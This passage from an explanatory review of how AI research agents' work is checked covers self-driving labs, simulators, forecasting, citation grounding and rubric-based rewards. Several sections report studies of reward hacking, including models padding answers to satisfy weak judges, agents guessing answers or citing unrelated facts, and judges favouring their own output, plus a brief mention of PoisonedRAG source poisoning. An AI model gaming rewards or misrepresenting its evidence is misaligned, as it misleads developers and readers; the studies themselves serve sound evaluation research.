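They argue that anyone claiming a new material must first try to explain the pattern with known materials. A-Lab instead checked whether its target material could explain the pattern. Similarly, the maths check in Yin's experiment confirmed that 2 was a solution but did not look for the missing solution, 0.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

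Two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this work for the journal.

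Szymanski and colleagues withdrew the claim of novelty in their correction, but they still disagree with their critics about some of the identifications. They report that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target, whereas the critics had often done so with known compounds alone. The corrected paper also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the critics' most common objection no longer affects the success rate. The results are still evidence that A-Lab can often make a compound it has not made before.

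The claim that a compound was new to science rested on a database search, because X-rays could not show this. According to Leeman and colleagues, the database that supplied the targets contains no disordered compounds.

### Language models directing experiments

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a much larger project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let GPT-5 design the experiments. The goal was to make protein more cheaply without living cells, by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-up bacteria and various chemicals. The researchers chose a protein that glows so that an instrument could measure the yield from the light.

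GPT-5 specified the mixtures for plates with 384 small wells. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then made four copies of each mixture, left them for about 20 hours and measured the light. GPT-5 received the results, wrote up its interpretation and designed the next round.

After six rounds in six months, the best mixture produced protein for $422 per gram. The best published recipe cost $698 per gram and yielded about a fifth less protein per litre. The paper reports 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580.

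The staff also contributed to the saving. Halfway through the experiment, they switched to a different DNA design, improved the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 web access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the best published recipe. Costs fell sharply in the next round, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The $698 figure comes from the published paper, not from a side-by-side test in Ginkgo's laboratory.

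A result can also change with the container. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes, which staff tested by hand, but only 0.29 in the plates that GPT-5 had used for most of its search. This is probably because the plates let in less oxygen. OpenAI cautions that the project tested only one protein and one production system.

The light readings also did not test GPT-5's explanations. GPT-5 had reasoned that certain energy-carrying molecules accounted for much of the cost, and suggested cheaper ingredients from which the mixture could make or regenerate them. Several of these ingredients were in the best recipes, but those recipes also contained less extract and less DNA than the published one, so their success doesn't show that GPT-5's reasoning was right. To test it, someone would have to remove one suggested ingredient at a time and keep everything else the same.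 In CAMEO's case, Kusne and colleagues attribute the large bandgap difference to tiny pockets of a second crystal structure. Microscope images confirm that the pockets exist, but the search did not test whether they cause the difference.

The time needed for an experiment differs greatly between these laboratories:

| System | One experiment | Number of experiments | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEO | An X-ray measurement of a ready-made spot | 19 in about 10 hours | About half an hour |
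| A-Lab | Mixing, heating and X-raying a powder | 353 in 17 days | At least 4 hours of heating |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | One protein-making mixture, in four copies | 29,527 in six months | About 20 hours, or about a month per round |

Ingredients can be a very small part of the cost of a laboratory check. The best published recipe costs $1,676 per litre, or about 3 cents for a 20-microlitre reaction and about 13 cents for four copies. The robots, plates and staff cost extra. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* puts the price of a Ginkgo system at a US national laboratory at $47 million.

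Some companies are building laboratories to supply data for training models. According to Scientific American, Lila Sciences uses its own experimental data and a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. Lila reports that this approach produced an experimental cell therapy for cancer at about 1% of the cost of the leading development effort. *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* (Evans and Desai, 2026) reports that Lila has raised $235 million and that Periodic Labs, another company in the field, started with $300 million.

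In principle, a measured yield can serve as the reward in RLVR, just as a test result does. At A-Lab's pace of about 21 recipes a day, a model would get enough results each day for two or three GRPO groups of eight attempts. The Ginkgo project averaged about 160 mixtures a day, enough for 20 groups. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, but these produce images of cells that an AI system has to interpret.

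### Simulators and learned surrogates

A simulator replaces an experiment with a calculation based on physical laws, while a learned surrogate uses a model fitted to earlier measurements or simulations. Both can evaluate far more candidates than a laboratory can, but the code may contain mistakes, and even correct code may produce results that don't match reality.

*Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysVEC, a system for catching mistakes in simulation code when agents try to reproduce figures from physics papers. An agent's program can run without errors and still simulate the wrong system. One program written by Claude Sonnet 4, for example, contained the wrong number of particles.

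PhysVEC first tests each function separately and then tests whether the functions work together. Once the program runs, PhysVEC checks the physics in three ways:

- A language model compares the code with a rubric, which lists how the program should define the physical system and configure the calculation.
- PhysVEC runs the program on cases with known results. A system of a few particles may have an exact solution, for example, and a symmetrical system may have to give a symmetrical result.
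- It repeats the calculation with more computing effort to see whether the result changes.

One task was to calculate how electrons spread out in a bowl-shaped trap. The rubric check found that the program used the wrong trap depth and left out a rescaling step. After corrections, the program passed all six tests with known results. PhysVEC then doubled the number of passes in the calculation from 40 to 80 and concluded that the energy had settled. The final figure was almost identical to the published one.

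Checking a program against known results is much stronger than asking a model whether the code looks right, but somebody has to supply those results. Deng and colleagues relied on human experts for the known results and the rubrics, and ran the physics checks on only 5 of their 100 tasks. A program that passes may still fail on larger systems, for which no exact solution is available. The checks also can't show that the equations describe a real material.

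Some of A-Lab's results did not match the calculations. The calculations predicted that one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen would be stable and that another, LaMnO₃, would be highly unstable. A-Lab tried to make the first and kept getting LaMnO₃, which chemists have made many times. Across all 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relation between calculated stability and success, partly because they had chosen only targets that the calculations rated as stable or nearly so. A compound's stability also doesn't determine how quickly it forms, and slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 failures.

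Calculated materials are therefore best treated as candidates. According to *From prediction to realization*, AI has identified millions of stable structures, but chemists had made only several hundred of them when the paper was published.

Surrogates often attach an uncertainty to each prediction, which helps in choosing experiments. The standard method that Kusne and colleagues compared with CAMEO adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction and measures the candidate with the highest total. Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.50 ± 0.05 for one composition and 0.40 ± 0.20 for another. With a multiple of 2, the totals are 0.60 and 0.80, so the method measures the second composition, whose greater uncertainty outweighs its lower prediction.

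A measurement can still be necessary when a surrogate's prediction has a small uncertainty, because the surrogate calculates that uncertainty from its own assumptions. A common assumption is that similar compositions have similar properties. This can fail where the crystal structure changes, and there a prediction can be wrong despite its small uncertainty. A laboratory can test an instrument's accuracy on a reference sample, but to test a surrogate's accuracy on a new kind of material, it has to measure some of that material.

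Searching makes the problem worse because the candidate with the highest prediction is likely to be one that the surrogate overestimates, even if the stated uncertainty is right for a typical candidate. Luck inflates the best of many held-out scores in the same way.

### Forecasts: a verdict that comes later

Some claims are about future events that nobody can test in a laboratory, such as whether a government will pass a law by March. A forecaster can give a probability now, and the outcome later settles the question. The forecaster can't have memorised the answer, because it doesn't exist yet.

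A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by forecasting 70%, but 0.30 by forecasting 100%. A fair comparison of forecasters needs many questions, because events with a probability of 80% still fail to happen one time in five.

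A Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecaster's probabilities but not the reasoning behind them, so a forecaster can score well with faulty reasoning. The question also has to be precise enough for people to agree later on what happened. To avoid waiting for outcomes, developers can test a model on past events, but its training data may describe those events.

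## Source grounding: checking a claim against documents

Many of a research agent's claims are about what other people have found, and the agent often can't repeat the work to test them. The usual check is source grounding, which compares a claim with the document it cites. Suppose a report says that a drug halves the risk of stroke, and cites a clinical trial. Checking this involves four questions, each harder than the one before:

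- Does the source exist? The agent may have invented the trial.
- Does it contain the statement? The trial may be real but have measured blood pressure, not strokes.
- Does it support the claim as worded? The risk may have halved only in men over 70.
- Is the source itself right? The trial may have been too small or badly run.

Software can usually determine whether a source exists. It can also search a document for an exact quotation or number, but recognising a paraphrase or an overstatement takes a language model, which makes mistakes. No automatic check can establish in general that a source is right.

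### Finding invented sources

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to research questions. When an address didn't work, they checked whether the page had ever existed by looking for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. The second range is an estimate because the archive has gaps.

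Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of both and also cited the most addresses, about 113 per question. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) likewise found that this agent gave by far the most citations that supported its claims, but its citation accuracy was well below that of Perplexity's agent.

Capable models can easily fix dead links when they have a tool to test them. When Rao and colleagues gave three models such a tool and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment.

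A developer can also prevent invented references by restricting what the agent may cite. The agent in *ATTRICITE* (2026) can cite only papers it has retrieved from an academic index, so every paper it cites exists, though it may still cite the wrong one.

### Measuring support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested what the cited pages say. Their software split the reports of 14 models into sentences, matched each sentence with its citations and downloaded the pages. A model judge then decided whether each page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Five of the models show the pattern:

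| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks a link will therefore nearly always find a real page on the right subject, but the page may not support the sentence that cites it.

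The true rate of support may be somewhat higher, because the judge failed claims when it was uncertain, as well as when the page contradicted them or didn't mention them. The software also applied a citation that came after several sentences to all of them, even if it belonged only to the last.

The cited pages supported a smaller share of the agents' claims as the agents searched more. With a limit of 2 tool calls, such as searches, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, they supported 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still relevant. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts from too many sources, but they did not test this explanation separately.

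The reliability of such figures depends on the judge. Ding and colleagues report that even specially trained judges level off at an F1 score of about 80% on AttributionBench, which tests whether judges can tell if a source supports a claim. (F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are supported with the share of supported claims that the judge accepts.) Judges do better on simple facts. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on 164 short factual statements and found that the judge was right 95.1% of the time.

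### Citations as a training reward

The easiest way to train a search agent is to ask questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. The agent is rewarded for a correct answer, so nobody has to judge its citations. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in a certain architect's home town and won a prize in a certain year. The agent can guess from the list of prizewinners without checking the birthplace, and it still earns the reward if the guess is right.

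Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of shortcut in training. They broke each question into about ten facts and counted how many the agent had supported with its citations and connected to its answer. Training on answers alone lowered the average from 4.5 to 4.0. They then added a bonus for supported facts:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × support

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and "support" is the number of supported facts divided by the highest number among the group's attempts. A correct answer with half the support of the best attempt earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however well cited. Training with this reward raised the average to 5.2. The agent also answered 24.8% of the questions on BrowseComp, a difficult search benchmark, compared with 18.9% after training on answers alone.

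Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited pages toward the bonus, so that the agent couldn't increase it by citing everything it found. When they stopped requiring the facts to connect to the answer, a smaller model learned to support unrelated facts, and its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. When they also gave the bonus for wrong answers, the score fell to 13.3%.

*ATTRICITE* trains an agent to find the paper cited in a published passage after the citation has been removed. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it finds that paper. This encourages persistent searching, but an agent that finds a different, equally good source receives no reward.

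Long reports have no single answer to compare, so Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, reward citations claim by claim. A model judge gives each claim a support score r of 1, 0.5 or 0, and a relevance score p of 1 or 0 for the cited text. An uncited claim that needs a citation gets r = 0, and one that doesn't need a citation gets full marks. The two scores combine into 2rp/(r + p), or 0 if both are zero, and the reward is:

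reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a retrieved text

For example, a report might make four claims. A fully supported claim scores 1, a partially supported one scores 0.67, one that lacks a needed citation scores 0, and one that needs no citation scores 1. The average is 0.67, so the report scores 0.8 if all its citations are valid.

A report would still earn 0.4 if every claim carried a valid but irrelevant citation. Copying sentences word for word from the sources is another easy way to score well, which Shao and colleagues discourage with additional grading criteria. They also continued one training run with and without the citation reward and found similar performance, so most of their system's improvement came from other rewards.

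Penalising unsupported claims can make a model say less. If the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports, an answer with one supported claim scores higher (100%) than an answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 (95%). *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training on this reward tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well can produce long, accurate answers to a different question, so the reward also needs to measure relevance.

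*Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes a stricter reward as one of its comparisons, giving no reward to an answer that contains any factual inconsistency. An answer with 19 consistent claims and one inconsistent claim therefore gets the same reward as one with 20 inconsistent claims, so the model has even more incentive to leave out anything doubtful.

### Correct citations, wrong conclusion

All these rewards treat the source as correct. Suppose ten teams run equally large trials of a drug that does nothing. By chance, patients on the drug recover 3, 2, 2 and 1 days sooner in four trials, later by the same amounts in four others, and no sooner or later in the last two. The average effect over all ten trials is zero, but journals publish only the four favourable ones, which is an example of publication bias.

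An agent that reviews the literature finds the four papers, reports each result accurately and concludes that the drug speeds recovery by two days on average. Every source exists and supports the sentence that cites it, and the conclusion follows from the published results. A judge that compares the review with its sources therefore has no reason to reject it. To expose the error, someone would have to look for the six missing trials, for instance in a register of planned studies.

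A confounder, a hidden difference between the groups being compared, can have the same effect even when no studies are missing. Suppose doctors give the useless drug to 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, while the untreated group has 20 mild cases and 80 severe ones. If 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones recover regardless of treatment, 80 of the 100 treated patients recover, compared with 50 of the untreated. A good judge should accept the claim that treated patients recovered more often and reject the claim that the drug helped them. But if the study includes the false claim that the drug helped, an agent can repeat it and cite the study accurately.

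Attackers can also plant false information in sources. Ding and colleagues describe an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which adding a handful of passages to a document collection changed a system's answers about 90% of the time. They know of no benchmark that tests the whole chain from the claim to the reliability of the source.

### Trials that nobody has run

In medicine, an agent may have no stronger check than comparing its claims with documents. Some agents help design clinical trials or predict their results. A trial's result would show whether a prediction was right, but people need the prediction beforehand, to decide whether and how to run the trial. If a pessimistic prediction leads a company to cancel the trial, there will be no result to check it against.

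According to Ding and colleagues, developers of such agents therefore try to make the reasoning open to inspection. The agent shows which features of the trial led to its prediction or, in diagnosis, which part of an image led to its conclusion. A doctor can then confirm that the evidence is real and the inference is not obviously mistaken. The agent can still be wrong, for example if it points to a genuine shadow on a chest X-ray but names the wrong disease.

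### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites a paper or the agent's own code. In the paper *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), experts checked 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that the agent had cited. They had to reproduce each result or find support for it themselves.

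| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Synthesis statements interpret results or combine them with the literature. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos did worse on these because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. The experts also found that it often overstated its claims. The audit suggests that an agent can get most of the individual facts right and still misinterpret them. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker et al., 2026) makes a similar point about whole papers, which can be invalid even when each section cites its sources properly.

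The sample is so small that, with 11 of 19 correct, the true accuracy for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and the difference between data analysis and literature could easily be due to chance. "Accurate" is also a weaker standard for literature statements, because an expert who found a supporting paper did not have to establish that the paper was right.

### What citations do for readers

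The best argument for source grounding is that it helps readers find errors, even when no automatic check can. Kosmos reads an average of 1,500 papers per run, and a reader who doubted one sentence might have to repeat much of that search if there were no citations to lead straight to the paper or the code. The agent in *DR Tulu* makes checking easier by citing the specific passage that supports a claim, whereas most commercial agents link only to the whole page.

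Readers can judge how far to trust a report by checking a sample of its statements. If 79.4% of the statements are accurate, as in the Kosmos audit, a reader who properly checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that is wrong. Readers can also use citations to spot missing evidence. For example, someone who knows of an unpublished trial of the useless drug can see that the review left it out.

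Citations help people check a claim only if they open the sources and know enough to judge them. Mitchener and colleagues say that experts need a lot of time to pick out Kosmos's valuable discoveries, since each report contains three or four lines of argument with about 25 claims apiece. Onweller and colleagues warn that working links to relevant pages may give readers false confidence.

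## Proxy rewards, rubrics and model judgement

Some tasks have no practical verifier. Suppose an agent proposes a plan for finding out why a drug fails in some patients. No program can test the plan, the experiments would take years, and no document settles whether they are worth doing. To train the agent on such plans, a developer still has to score each one, and must use a proxy reward in place of the real goal.

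The simplest proxies are convenient metrics, such as citation counts. Important papers often attract citations, but so do papers on fashionable subjects. An agent rewarded for citations could therefore earn a high reward by choosing fashionable subjects. Citations also take years to arrive, so the developer would have to train on predicted citations, and the agent could exploit mistakes in the predictions as well.

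When no formal, executable or physical check is available, a model can provide the score instead. The model may imitate preferences it has learned from people, apply a list of written criteria, or grade its own work.

### Reward models and self-agreement

With a reward model, developers pay for human judgement once and reuse it. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a model to give each answer a score r that fits their choices. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

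probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answers A and B both score 1, the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to bring these predictions closer to the annotators' actual choices. The trained reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has compared.

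A reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike those the annotators saw. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such answers because it reinforces whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues showing that the reward can keep rising while real quality falls.

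A developer can train a model without annotators by rewarding it for giving its own most common answer. If a model attempts a maths problem eight times and answers 12 five times and 15 three times, the training software treats 12 as correct. Under GRPO, each attempt that ended in 12 then gets an advantage of +0.77 and each that ended in 15 gets −1.29. This makes the model more reliable if the answer is 12, but suppresses the right answer if it is 15. Agreement rises in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the reward which has happened.

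The developer can also ask the model to grade its own work. Ding and colleagues report that in ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish correct results from flawed ones when it graded its own work. They also found that agents that turn data into written analyses mostly grade themselves.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric divides one large judgement into several small ones. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays. According to Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, AI developers adopted it partly because a single score gave them little idea why an answer was good or bad. Some rubrics grade several qualities on a scale. Others, which Chen and colleagues call atomic, ask only yes-or-no questions. Training with an atomic rubric works like this:

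1. An expert or a model writes a list of criteria for a prompt and gives each one a weight. Faults get negative weights.
2. The model in training writes several responses to the prompt.
3. A model judge reads each response and decides which criteria apply to it.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. GRPO makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In the fourth step, a response earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and of every fault it avoids:

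reward = (weights of merits present + weights of faults absent) / sum of all weights

Minus signs don't count in this sum. They only mark which criteria are faults.

Suppose a model is asked whether a study shows that a drug works. Patients who took the drug recovered two days sooner than those who didn't, but doctors had given it mainly to patients with mild cases. One response reports the two-day difference, mentions that doctors chose who got the drug, notes the small sample and short follow-up, advises patients to consult a doctor, and concludes that the drug works. Another response says only that the study can't show this, because doctors gave the drug to patients who would have recovered sooner anyway.

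| Criterion | Weight | Long, wrong response | Short, correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the difference in recovery time | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains how patients came to get the drug | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Names two limitations of the study | 2 | Yes | No |
| Advises patients to consult a doctor | 1 | Yes | No |
| Concludes that the drug sped up recovery | −2 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **0.4** |

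The judge has made no mistakes here, and the rubric does penalize the false conclusion. But the penalty is only 2 points out of 10, and the long response earns the other 8. In a GRPO group with four responses of each kind, the wrong ones would get an advantage of +1 and the correct ones −1.

Adding up criteria raises the same difficulty. When the research group Epoch AI graded models on its own work tasks, the leading models met 65% of the rubric on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions if an employee had submitted it.

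### Judges that give credit too easily

A rubric reward can go wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric has the wrong criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having several models grade the same responses. A single judge applied the rubric during training. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubric, so any difference in score came from the judge. The panel's models then compared responses without a rubric. Where they reversed their rubric-based verdict, the rubric was probably at fault.

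The team, from the data company Scale AI, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The stronger judge costs much more to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common in training.

Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

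| Training judge | Subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The third column gives the share of all judged criteria that the judge credited but the panel's majority rejected. A judge that wrongly credited one medical criterion in ten at the start was therefore wrong about most of what the model later learned to do. The judge's reward kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. Larger models had the same problem. In medical runs of models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

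HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. Under the weak judge, the model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the stronger judge, it reached 31.6% by step 450.

The researchers also used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of the criterion, such as one that named one limitation when the criterion asked for two. In 35%, it credited something the response only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

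Running a panel of leading models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated how likely the same model would be to write those responses without the rubric. If training is working, the model's behavior without the rubric should move closer to its behavior with it. This measure, which they call the self-internalization gap, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores. In every run, its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's best score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

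In the same tests, the untrained model scored 0.75 from the panel in medicine when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Much of the model's difficulty was therefore in guessing which points the rubric would include, rather than in making those points.

### Rubrics that leave out what matters

With the stronger judge in medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

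| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria about what a response should include carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried 8.6%. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of "include" criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of incorrect claims grew with it.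 The researchers did not train on a rebalanced rubric, so they present this explanation as a correlation.

A stronger judge reduced the drop in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the stronger one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The evidence about judges is firmer than the evidence about rubrics. Human experts labelled about 3,200 verdicts on single criteria in each subject. Against these labels, the three panel members had F1 scores of 79% to 81%, and GPT-4o-mini had 74% to 76%. But GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel at 80%, so some of the credits the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been correct.

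The finding about rubrics is based on models' judgements of whole responses. The models were instructed to score a long response with several errors lower than a short, accurate one. This standard is reasonable, but it partly determines the result. Each of the four main runs was also done only once.

The effect was much smaller on HealthBench, where "avoid" criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. The panel's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, while the model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31% over the same training. A model can therefore gain ten points on a rubric benchmark, even one written by physicians, and still give slightly worse answers overall.

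### Better rubric rewards

Rubrics can still supply a useful reward where a pass or fail gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. They used GRPO, which can learn only from groups whose attempts receive different rewards. Only 6.5% of groups met that condition with a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% with a graded reward.

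To build the graded reward, the researchers, at the investment company Vanguard, had experts assess about 100 rewritten questions and explain their verdicts. They turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and dates in the question. Before training, they checked that a model applying the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts did. The final reward was a weighted average:

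reward = a × retrieval score + (1 − a) × rubric score

Here *a* sets the balance between the two, and a program calculates the retrieval score from the position of passages containing the answer. This graded reward improved search results by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another, compared with pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal and colleagues tested it on public questions with known answers, so the result is good evidence for graded rewards but weaker evidence that a rubric can replace the answers.

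*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) reduces the number of decisions left to the judge by using a program to check every criterion it can. For example, if the model must describe a photograph of a station, one criterion might be that the clock shows 10:15. A language model copies the time from the response without access to the right answer, and a program compares that time with the right answer. Only criteria that require understanding language go to a model judge. The judge has no access to the photograph, because it might otherwise work out the time and credit a response that never mentioned it.

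Yu and colleagues also mark some criteria as essential, and a response that fails any of them gets no reward. In the drug example, making it essential to avoid the false conclusion would reduce the long response's reward from 0.8 to 0, below that of the short one. The rubric's author must still foresee which error matters most. Across 15 benchmarks of questions about images, the whole method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR, depending on the training data.

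### Self-preference, position and length

Judges also have biases that don't depend on any rubric. One is self-preference, the tendency to rate their own output above equally good work by others. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

An agent's slight preference for its own work does little harm when the pieces it compares are equally good, but a stronger preference is more serious because it can lead the agent to discard a better draft than its own.

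In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), language models with different trained characters judged stories. They favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly, but a judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories. Replacing one judge with another can therefore change the results even when neither favours itself.

Self-preference is hard to rule out when a model judges its own work against that of other systems. In a Carnegie Mellon test described by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each tackled 15 open scientific problems, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, judged the papers. It found no violations of scientific standards in 11 of its own papers and in six by GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best system. Astra may have done the best work. Scientists who reviewed its verdicts agreed with all of those on the direction of the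 research, but with only about two thirds of those on scientific quality, which leaves room for bias. A second judge from another company would have been a useful check.

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked models to choose between two candidates for benefits such as promotions and loans, and most of them systematically favoured the candidate listed first. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a developer always lists the new model's answer first, the new model will appear to win 60 to 40. The developer can remove this advantage by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Mahmoud and colleagues did in their comparisons without a rubric.

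Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Rubrics can produce a similar effect even with an accurate judge, because a longer answer has more chances to include what the criteria require. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, the correlation between length and "include" criteria met was 0.53, while for "avoid" criteria it was close to zero. But when asked about conciseness, the same panel models rated the longer responses much lower. How a judge treats length depends heavily on what the developer asks it to assess.

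### A writer trained against its reviewer

These biases matter most when a developer pairs a model that writes papers with a model that reviews them, and trains the writer on the reviewer's scores. Suppose the reviewer can't rerun the analysis, so a correct analysis raises its score by only half a point on average. A confident tone raises the score by a full point. The writer produces eight papers, two of each possible combination:

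| Paper | Reviewer's score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 6.5 | +1.34 |
| Wrong and confident | 6.0 | +0.45 |
| Correct and cautious | 5.5 | −0.45 |
| Wrong and cautious | 5.0 | −1.34 |

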